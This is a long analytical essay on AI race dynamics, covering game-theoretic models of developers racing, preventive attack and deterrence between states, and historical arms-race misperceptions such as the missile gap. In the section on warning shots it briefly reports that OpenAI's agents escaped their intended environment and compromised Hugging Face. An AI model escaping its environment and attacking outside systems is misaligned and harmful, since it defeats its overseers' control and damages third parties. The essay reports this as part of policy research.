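Two rivals can both believe they are the safer one, though at most one of them is right. The premium reverses when a developer thinks its rival is safer. If it thinks the rival is five points safer, its threshold is 4.5 instead of 3.0. Credible outside comparisons of safety could therefore slow the less careful developer, if it believed them. A long enough horizon would remove the premium, because the chance of success would approach certainty for both developers.

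### If both sides can wait

Tan's model has no payoff for a world in which neither developer deploys. In the two-year example with an AGI worth 10, the leader expects to lose 4.4 and the follower 6.7. If both held off, neither would lose anything for the time being. A developer that expected its rival to hold off would compare −4.4 with 0, and D would again affect its decision.

Tan compares the AGI race with nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, a side that does not strike first keeps the status quo, which is worth about zero. The threshold for striking is then (I+(1−π)D)/π, which rises with the destructiveness of war. This is the same formula as the survival threshold with S = 0. The two cases differ only in the assumption that, in the AGI race, the rival will deploy if you do not.

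The same assumption explains why the preemption model differs from the RAND model. In the RAND model, a country may expect its rival to hold back, so the shared harm can sustain restraint. Tan replies that the RAND model covers the choice before a race begins, while the preemption model covers a race already under way, when each side assumes the other will accelerate. But developers can also change their expectations of each other during a race.

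In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, firms can pause at any time, and a high enough risk deters them from racing. A leader that slows down lets safety research catch up, so it is safer for a while even if its rival keeps racing. In Tan's model, the follower gains no safety by waiting, because the leader deploys anyway.

A leader may lose little by trying restraint. In one modeled example, a leader slows until its rival catches up, finds that the rival will not slow down, and goes back to racing. It ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. A pause is easier to begin early, however. Once capabilities have run far ahead of safety, the leader does better to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth and continued danger.

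Restraint is easier for these firms than for Tan's developers, who compete for a single prize. Tan's result fits best when a rival is ready to deploy now, will not be persuaded to wait, and would gain a decisive strategic advantage. It fits less well when two companies are both a year from AGI and each can see whether the other is slowing down.

### Sharing the prize and watching the rival

Tan proposes two ways to eliminate the dangerous range. First, a regulator could require the leader to post collateral, which it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. The penalty would have to be 2D to make a developer as cautious as someone who counted the harm to both sides, but Tan concedes that nobody could pay this if D were the cost of global ruin. Second, the developers could agree to share the prize. In the example, the follower's share would have to be 37% with ten years of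 safety research and 47% with two, so a shorter horizon requires a larger share for the follower.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model by Armstrong and colleagues with an agreement that the winner will give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing is then less bad, which has the same effect as lower enmity. If enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.25, the leader chooses a safety level of 25%. If the firms pledge half the prize to causes they like moderately well (in the model, giving them the prize is 40% as bad as a disaster), safety rises to 40%. Firms have more reason to join when the competition is more dangerous, so an agreement might become easier as the risk grows. Enforcing it would be difficult, however. Bova and colleagues note that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break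 its promise.

Monitoring could calm a race while AGI is distant but speed it up when AGI is near. Tan reasons that a leader who can see that its rival is years behind has no need to preempt it and can wait until deployment is worth the risk. But a lagging developer that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing.

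Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster caused by AI, would do little to slow the race, because it would change only the players' estimate of D. This goes beyond what the model supports, since an accident could also persuade developers that their systems are less likely to be safe, and a lower π raises the preemption threshold. In August 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after which OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. A partial pause by one company is weak evidence against Tan's prediction.

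### More firms and more resources

Tan argues that the catastrophe cost would still cancel with more than two developers, but does not work out how the number of developers affects the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this effect. In the model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" if it gets there. When a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

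Firms in the model can expect to benefit from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the authors work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This reasoning is close to Tan's cancellation effect.

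Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises the risk of doom depends on whether the number of competitors is above the critical size. With few competitors, extra resources can let firms invest in safety as well as speed. In a crowded race, they make doom more likely. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded market and increase it in a concentrated one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, or a public project that prioritises safety, can also reduce the risk in some conditions.

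The effect of the number of competitors depends on where the danger comes from. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents an earlier model in which players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. In this model, two competitors are enough to create the danger, and adding more makes the players less reckless.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the problem with a model of the "takeoff" from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable.

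| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% for three racing labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and fitted the strength of competition to match labs that spend half their computing power on research. The figures for three labs are therefore not findings. The comparisons between rows are more informative, though these also depend on that fit.

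Each of these labs affects the total risk through its own speed, so the risk of catastrophe still bears on how fast it chooses to go. But with three labs, each counts only a third of the danger it adds, while it keeps the whole benefit of a better chance at the prize. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12% if the prize no longer depended on speed, and to 33% if the labs still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger it added. Competition for the prize is therefore the larger cause of the hurry here, though the two causes reinforce each other. Gan also finds that labs race faster if the takeoff would last less than about 13 months, assuming that a head start matters as much as before.

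The two models differ on what one firm can achieve by slowing down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down if one company convincingly commits to a slower, safer course. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one of three labs has no effect on the others, and a large one makes them slow down only part of the way. If the prize were smaller relative to what each lab would keep anyway, a small slowdown would make rivals speed up.

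In Gan's model, labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set if each immediately published all its capability findings, because no lab could then get ahead. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information raises the risk, because the teams in their model learn only who is ahead and do not receive each other's technology. In practice, labs would publish late and incompletely, and foreign rivals would also read what they published.

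### Whether short timelines mean fewer racers

If fewer racers make AGI safer, it might be better for AGI to arrive before more developers can compete. OpenAI made a related argument in a 2023 statement, reposted on the forum LessWrong as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. Many at the company thought the safest combination was a short timeline and a slow takeoff, a gradual move from the first AGI to much more powerful systems. Shorter timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination" and likely to leave less of a compute overhang, a stock of unused computing power that developers could suddenly apply to a new method.

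*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes this case more fully. Better hardware, new capital or the end of a ban on large training runs could later cause a jump in computing power, which could make progress more abrupt. A year during takeoff is also more useful to safety researchers than a year before it, because they can study the systems that matter. The post concedes that other safety gains could outweigh those from a slow takeoff.

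The claim that the leader might face fewer close rivals if AGI came soon has some support. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, Forethought expects China and the United States to be about equally likely to lead in a world where AI research becomes fully automated only by the end of 2045. But Forethought also expects takeoff to be slower on this long timeline, the opposite of OpenAI's view. The same analysis, posted as *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, adds that institutions would have more warning and a better strategic understanding by then. The overhang argument can also support the opposite conclusion, because if AGI arrived while companies could still buy many more chips, they could scale it up quickly.

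The reduction in risk from having fewer racers would also have to offset the added risk from less preparation. In Gan's model, cutting the number of labs from three to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points. In the example of Tan's thresholds, cutting safety research from ten years to two raises it by 53 percentage points. The two figures come from different models and can't be compared directly, but the number of racers alone clearly doesn't determine the risk.

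Events since 2023 have partly supported OpenAI's view on coordination, since leading developers became more willing to discuss slowing down together as AGI seemed closer. Axios quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Fudenberg and Koh recount that after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

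The hoped-for slow takeoff looks less likely, given METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled. The race also has several competitors. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects the accord to lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race, since each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. In the model, raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, but the labs also increase their capability research from 50% to 75%.

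## Strategic analysis of preventive attack and the fear of a rival's breakthrough

In most of the models discussed so far, a developer that fears a rival's breakthrough can only speed up or hold back. A government can also attack the rival's AI programme. A preventive attack uses force, sabotage or a cyberattack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It differs from a preemptive attack in the military sense, which targets an enemy about to strike, and from preemption in the race models, which means deploying early. Political scientists explain preventive war largely by how big, fast and near a shift in power seems to be.

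### The commitment problem

War destroys things both sides value, so two governments that agreed on who would probably win could both gain by settling without a fight. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon explained why they may still fail to settle. One reason is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve. Another is the commitment problem, in which a side about to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its new strength. Robert Powell later showed how a shift in power can lead to war even when both sides have complete information, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) treats as the standard example.

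For example, suppose a declining country and a rising country divide benefits worth 100 a year. Each values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 1,000. If they fight, the winner keeps all future benefits, and each country loses 200 from the war. The declining country has a 70% chance of winning today, so attacking is worth 0.7 × 1,000 − 200 = 500. If its chance of winning fell to 20%, attacking would be worth nothing, and the rising country could take everything without a fight.

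Both countries would prefer a lasting deal to war. A deal that gave the declining country 55 a year forever would be worth 550 to it and 450 to its rival, while war would be worth 500 to the declining country and 100 to its rival. But nothing would make the rising country keep this deal after the shift. The most it can reliably offer is all of this year's 100. The declining country therefore attacks if 500 is more than 100 plus 90% of what its own position will be worth next year.

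| Declining country's chance of winning | Value of attacking now | Most it can get by waiting | Choice this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 70% to 65% next year, then stays there | 500 | 505 | Wait |
| Falls from 70% to 20% next year | 500 | 100 | Attack |
| Falls from 70% to 20% in equal steps over five years | 500 | 460 | Attack |
| Falls from 70% to 20% in equal steps over ten years | 500 | 505 | Wait |
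| Falls from 70% to 20% all at once, five years from now | 500 | 550 | Wait |

If a country's chances of winning a war decline over ten years, yearly concessions from its rival make up for each small loss, and the two can avoid war altogether. If its chances will instead collapse suddenly in five years, the country accepts concessions until the last year before the collapse, then attacks. A government that mistakenly came to believe the collapse was one year away instead of five would attack immediately.

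Since nobody knows when AGI will arrive, it is more realistic to model its arrival with a yearly probability than with a fixed date. Suppose that each year the declining country's chance of winning either stays at 70% or collapses to 20%. The country then attacks if it believes the yearly probability of collapse is above about 11%, regardless of the true probability.

### Beliefs about AGI and the decision to attack

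Karl Mueller of RAND applies this kind of reasoning to AGI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume that RAND produced with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Mueller argues that the real rate of progress towards AGI matters less for stability than what leaders believe about it. Leaders might attack because they think a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, even if the technology could never provide one. They might also do nothing while a real breakthrough approached.

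Leaders who fear a rival's AGI will attack only if they also believe that attacking will improve their position. Mueller notes that China's leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. In that case, they would want to spy on American laboratories and would have little reason to damage them.

The possible targets include data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them. An attacker could use missiles, hackers, saboteurs or assassins. States have used or considered using most of these against nuclear programmes. A covert cyberattack would cost far less than the war in the example, which makes it more tempting, but it might only delay the rival, and the attacker would then face the same choice again.

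Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine the choice in more detail. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists their four variables: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems. The example covers the first three directly but assumes that conflict is inevitable, since the rising country takes everything as soon as it can. If leaders expected a stronger rival to leave them alone, they would have much less reason to attack.

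According to Burdette and Demelash, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to rapidly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the first mover's lead to last. Slow adoption would reduce the danger, because a country that was behind would have time to catch up. Recursive self-improvement would increase the danger if it led to quick military gains. These beliefs became more common in 2026 as timelines shortened, although a forecast that AI will soon automate research is weak evidence of how soon armies could use the results.

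Even so, Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war low in absolute terms. The later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this conclusion and also finds that an attack is more likely to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The first country to build AGI could be like the declining country in the example, strong now but expecting its rivals to catch up. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes the same temptation to attack before others get AGI and identifies the threat of nuclear retaliation as the main deterrent. If this is right, the danger could continue, or even grow, after one side had won the race.

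### Whether ambiguity or speed is the greater danger

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues in the RAND volume that the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. Kreps starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. Uncertainty makes this worse, because a state that can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones assumes they are offensive. Kreps points to the repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962. States can use satellites and inspectors to count missiles, but much of what matters in AI is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters.

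Kreps therefore thinks that a faster transition to AGI could be safer if the leading governments and companies can track each other's progress through signs such as published evaluations and the scale of training runs. AGI might then help prevent wars, because governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how a rival would interpret a blockade or a new military doctrine. Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may be at a disadvantage, and that leaders may trust faulty simulations too much.

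Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on AI policy at OpenAI, argues in the same volume that speed is itself a danger. Companies in a close race cut corners on safety, as Brundage infers partly from shorter testing times, and the harm from cutting corners grows as AI becomes more capable. Militaries that automate in order to keep up could stumble into a "flash war", in which their systems escalate a clash before people can intervene. A government might also strike first because it thinks that a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. (Brundage calls this preemptive war, though in Mueller's terms it is mostly preventive.)

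Brundage uses the Cold War to explain why short timelines are a particular worry. The nuclear powers needed years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction, set up communication channels and learn how the other side thought. The balance of AI capabilities could change within weeks or months. Leaders might then attack on incomplete information because they believed they had very little time left to act.

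Part of this disagreement comes from different timelines. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, though systems with some of its properties might come sooner. Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Shortening a 20-year period of suspicion could prevent many crises. But if AGI is a year or two away, going faster would shorten that period only slightly and would mainly take time away from testing and negotiation.

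Kreps's argument for visibility still applies on short timelines, perhaps more strongly, because a rival's capabilities can change a great deal between intelligence reports. But visibility has not kept up with faster progress, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. Kreps's hope that AGI would calm crises depends on governments first agreeing on how to test and use the simulations, which they would have little time to do if AGI arrived in 2027.

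Visibility also cannot solve the commitment problem, which can cause war even when both sides know everything. In the example, a declining country that put the chance of a sudden collapse at 5% a year would wait, but one that saw clear proof of a collapse next year would attack. Visibility helps if it shows that a feared rival is further from AGI than it seemed, or that its lead would be small, but it can do harm if it confirms that a large breakthrough is imminent.

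Kreps and Brundage agree more on policy than the titles of their papers suggest. Both want outsiders to be able to track large computing clusters, and Brundage also proposes common safety standards, audits, and penalties for states or companies that refuse to comply. Brundage points out, however, that governments spent years on the research and negotiation behind earlier arms control agreements. Believing that AGI is near may make them more willing to negotiate, but it leaves them less time to work out how to verify an agreement.

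### What nuclear weapons would still protect

Fearon, whose work on the causes of war underlies much of this debate, doubts that AGI would change the balance of power enough to justify an attack. In the RAND volume, Fearon argues that a country with secure nuclear forces can destroy the cities of an invader with a far stronger economy and army. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy compared with its main opponents, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. By the same reasoning, even if AGI gave the United States or China a much larger economy, that country could not conquer the other.

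To remove this protection, a country with AGI would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence against them. A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The rival could respond by using decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or choosing its movements at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in by sea.

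Secure nuclear forces limit what a rising country can take after the shift and make it more costly to attack that country beforehand. In the example, if war cost each country 700 instead of 200, attacking would be worth nothing to the declining country, and it would do better to wait even if it expected to lose all its future benefits. But if its leaders expected their rival to destroy their state, and counted that as a loss of 1,000, waiting would be worth −800 and they would attack. At a war cost of 2,000, attacking would be worth −1,300, and they would wait even if they expected their state to be destroyed.

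So leaders who accept Fearon's argument have little reason to attack. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, another publication from Perry World House, similarly argues that AGI would give first movers less of an advantage in war than many people expect, because opponents adapt and major wars are hard to win decisively. It adds that this weakens the incentives for haste, secrecy and attack only to the extent that policymakers believe it. A government that wrongly believes its nuclear forces are about to become useless could still attack.

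Fearon says that the argument does not depend critically on when AGI arrives, but concedes that shorter timelines could plausibly be more destabilising because they make panicked responses more likely. A country that thinks AGI might expose its submarines needs years to build alternatives, and until then its forces would be less secure than Fearon assumes. Turning AGI's ideas into working weapons would also take time, because a country would have to build factories and train troops. A short timeline to AGI is therefore most dangerous if the new military capabilities come mainly from software, such as cyberattacks on command systems.

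The argument also covers only part of what leaders fear, mainly invasion and coercion over vital interests. It allows that a country with AGI might win fights over less important territory or against opponents without nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks the bigger danger is that AGI could help small groups make biological and other weapons. Rival governments share an interest in preventing that, and attacking each other's data centres would do little to help.

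### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then led the data company Scale AI. The paper describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a situation in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

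Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states have reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, because the rival may use it to dominate everyone else or may lose control of it and endanger everyone, including states that took no part. Other states could covertly interfere with training runs and, if necessary, physically attack data centres. If every government knows this, none should try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues combine this threat with measures to keep AI out of terrorists' hands and to keep the United States competitive.

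MAIM would avoid the commitment problem by preventing the shift in power, since a state that never gets a decisive advantage does not have to promise not to use one. But the proposal relies on the threat alone being enough to deter states. If a state went ahead anyway, its rivals would have to attack or accept the shift.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), by three RAND researchers, was among the first critiques of MAIM. Mazarr later restated and extended its objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, which makes the threat of attack hard to believe. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which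 to attack. A state that thought it could finish before anyone stopped it might even speed up, since a working superintelligence could protect it from sabotage.

Mazarr also thinks the nuclear comparison is backwards. Mutually assured destruction was stable because neither side could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, each side has to be ready to strike first based on uncertain signs that the other is close to a breakthrough. The RAND critics warned that this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

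As AGI seems nearer, the threat may become more believable, because states have a stronger motive to carry it out. The decisive signs might also be easier to recognise, for example if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. But the attacker would have less time to confirm what was happening, choose its targets and give the rival a chance to stop. In the earlier example, both countries could identify the best time to attack, which was the last year before the shift. With MAIM, governments would have to guess the last safe moment, and shorter timelines would make a wrong guess more likely, so the threat may also become more dangerous to rely on.

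### Making an attack less useful

Another way to prevent attacks is to make them unlikely to work. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on surviving the transition to AGI without a disaster, whatever course the transition takes. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons. They present this as neither a way to win the race nor a way to slow it down.

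Burdette and Demelash likewise recommend dispersed, hardened and duplicated data centres, so that no single attack could stop progress. This makes an attack less useful without adding much to the defender's offensive power, so it threatens rivals less than most military preparations do. But it conflicts directly with MAIM, because dispersed and hardened data centres are harder to sabotage. A rival that had relied on its ability to stop American progress might decide to attack before the new data centres were ready.

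Resilience is also harder to achieve on a short timeline. As Mueller points out, the defender pays most of the costs in advance, and protection may slow its own AI research. The more valuable it looks to reach AGI first, the worse those delays seem. The attacker can choose whichever weak point remains, so half-finished defences may achieve little. A cheap covert attack could be worth trying even with a small chance of success. A government that waits until AGI looks imminent before protecting its data centres may have time to improve cybersecurity and guard key staff, but not to rebuild its power supply.

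Mazarr combines resilience with reassurance in a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while improving their intelligence gathering, continuing to develop AI and preparing society for AI-related disruption. Mazarr considers this realistic because superintelligence will probably emerge gradually and unevenly. Such gradual change would resemble the ten-year decline in the example, where concessions are enough to keep the peace.

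The acceleration reported in 2026 somewhat weakens this assumption, since gains that once took years may now take months. Mazarr could still be right, because AI could advance quickly in research while changing armies and economies much more slowly. But Mazarr's strategy depends on leaders seeing the transition as gradual, and Mazarr concedes that a single profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could make them fear strategic defeat.

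### Whether a leading state can promise restraint

Reassurance is a direct attempt to solve the commitment problem. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". A public promise is weak evidence because an aggressive government could easily make the same one. AGI makes the promise especially hard to believe for two reasons. A penalty that matters today may be trivial to a country that has become overwhelmingly powerful. Governments also change, and even the same leaders may want different things once they could dominate everyone.

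Governments usually make promises more believable by accepting some cost. Patell and Guest find that staking a reputation or spending money up front works badly here, while escrow, a much less familiar method, is more promising:

- A government can stake its reputation on a promise. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage might no longer need other countries' trust, and its own voters might not punish it for gaining from a broken promise.
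- It can spend money now to show good intentions. But an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding an attack while it builds AGI, so it would pay as well.
- It can put assets in escrow and lose them if it breaks its promise. This changes its incentives directly, but the assets would have to be worth more than whatever it could gain by dominating its rivals.

More ambitiously, the United States could try to make trampling impossible by building AI that lacks the necessary capabilities or refuses to use them against other countries. But developers cannot yet make refusals fully reliable. Rivals would also have to verify that known systems had these limits and that no secret system existed without them. An AI that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that helped people design them, or help build a successor without the same limits.

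A rival's uncertainty makes the task easier, because the rival doesn't have to be completely convinced of American restraint. It will fear trampling only if it thinks that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that the United States would use it. Suppose it puts the probabilities of these for the coming year at 50%, 50% and 40%, with the second and third each assuming that the previous condition holds. The overall probability is then 10%, just below the one-in-nine threshold in the earlier example. If faster AI progress raised the first two probabilities to 80%, the overall probability would be about 26%, and the rival would attack. To prevent this, the United States would have to reduce the third probability, that it would use an advantage, from 40% to about 17%.

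Restraint therefore becomes harder to demonstrate as AGI seems nearer, even if American intentions stay the same. The methods available in time are also weaker. Diplomacy can start immediately, and developers could soon write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the guidelines for their models' behavior, but hardware that enforces limits on what AI systems can do might take several years to develop. Racing hard in the meantime would undermine verbal reassurance because, as Mueller notes, foreign governments tend to believe actions over words.

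National pride could also cause trouble. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on how rapid AI progress could change the reasons for war, suggests that leaders may refuse to give up sovereignty even if global coordination requires it. Escrow and foreign inspection would both require a leading state to give up sovereignty just as it was about to become stronger.

### Disbelief as a protection against war

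All of these dangers depend on leaders taking AGI seriously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that many will not, because superintelligence is still theoretical and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They would find it hard to justify attacking a nuclear power over what looked like ordinary commercial research. In the example, a government that put the yearly chance of the collapse at 2% would not attack, even if the real chance was 50%. The same disbelief would leave it unprepared for losing control of AI.

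This argument fits Mazarr's account of both sides. American officials and AI leaders think they are ahead and can stay there, while most Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Neither view gives much reason for an attack. The evidence is limited, though, because outsiders do not know what intelligence agencies tell their leaders, and leaders who are worried have reasons to hide it.

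Leaders who doubt AGI could also change their minds quickly. The *Triple Risk* paper suggests that states might accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of self-improvement. A dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be more dangerous then. Fearon's reasons for caution would still apply to leaders who believed in AGI, since they would face nuclear retaliation and could not be sure of destroying the rival's programme.

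Clark sees an awkward choice for government advisers. Explaining how powerful AI could become might help leaders prepare, but it might also persuade them that they cannot let a rival get it first. Keeping quiet would not remove that danger if AI progress soon became obvious anyway. Leaders who learned of it late would have the same reasons to attack, but without hardened data centres or tested agreements, and with little time to find out what their rival intended.

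## Historical cases of races driven by beliefs about a rival's progress

Many secret records from the Second World War and the Cold War are now public, so historians can compare what leaders believed about a rival's weapons with what the rival was actually doing. The best-known cases involve nuclear weapons and missiles. The main questions in each case are what a government believed, whether it was right, what the belief led it to do, and what changed when better information arrived.

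### The fear of a German atomic bomb

Scientists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Werner Heisenberg and other leading physicists stayed there to work. Many on the Allied side believed Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. American scientists' fears peaked in mid-1942. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, quotes a memo from that June by Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago. Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready.

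Compton had no access to intelligence about the German work and was judging Germany's progress by America's. The more feasible a bomb looked to the Americans, the more they worried that Germany was already building one. The warning also helped Compton's case for speeding up the American project.

That same month, Germany decided against a crash programme, as Belfield and Ruhl recount in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The Germans also thought the Americans were extremely unlikely to succeed. They continued some small-scale research on reactors. The two sides had much the same scientific knowledge, and each wrongly assumed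 that the other would reach the same conclusion as it had.

Fear of Germany helped move American nuclear work from research to production. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year. The same fear led to attacks, which Fuhrmann describes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. British commandos tried to destroy a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it in 1943, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying its heavy water in 1944.

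By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic programme was making little progress. Heisenberg's movements were easy to follow, and there was no sign of the industrial effort needed to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but he would not treat the matter as settled until someone could explain reports that Germany had enough raw material. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June, he was describing the race in the past tense. In November, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific leader of a mission that inspected captured German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the Allies had seized the German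 materials and scientists in spring 1945.

The Manhattan Project continued partly because no intelligence could rule out a German bomb. Wellerstein argues that the prospect was so unacceptable that any remaining doubt could justify almost anything. The purpose of the American bomb had also gradually shifted from deterring Germany to attacking Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, once it was clear there was no race with Germany.

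Belfield and Ruhl accept that scientists who knew so little about Germany's progress were right to back the Manhattan Project in 1942. Belfield's earlier essay, *Are you really in a race?* (2022), suggests that the project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, but this depends on a guess about how much a peacetime government would have spent. The project more clearly helped the Soviet Union, the rival that did matter, whose spies stole secrets that helped it to test its own bomb by 1949.

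### The missile gap

The United States made a similar mistake in peacetime. In August 1957, the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In November, the Gaither Report, written for President Eisenhower, warned of a "missile gap". By the summer of 1958, the CIA and the Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have several hundred ICBMs, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1960 or 1961, with thousands to follow. A force that size could have destroyed most American bombers in a surprise attack and prevented the United States from retaliating.

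In 1961, a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four ICBMs, all at one site, while the United States had about 40. These figures and the earlier forecasts come from the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war at RAND at the time. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages". Ellsberg thought the Soviet Union could have built many more than it did, so the analysts' main mistake was to assume it would build as many as it could. The American Army and Navy had disputed the high forecasts, to little effect.

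The supposed missile gap prompted a crash programme of American missile building, which Belfield thinks brought ICBMs forward by about five years. The build-up continued after the intelligence was corrected, and by 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs. American officials evidently had other reasons for wanting them, so it is hard to say how much smaller the force would have been with accurate intelligence.

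Correcting the belief in a missile gap also carried risks. In October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, gave a speech signalling to the Soviet Union that Washington knew there was no gap. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier and took the speech as a deliberate humiliation. Belfield suggests that this contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later, though the link is speculative. The same period produced much of the theory of arms control, and some of the theorists later contributed to the first nuclear arms control agreement between the two countries, in 1972.

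The missile gap followed a similar error about bombers. Between 1954 and 1957, American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had only 30 of its M-4 bombers in 1956 and never built more than 93.

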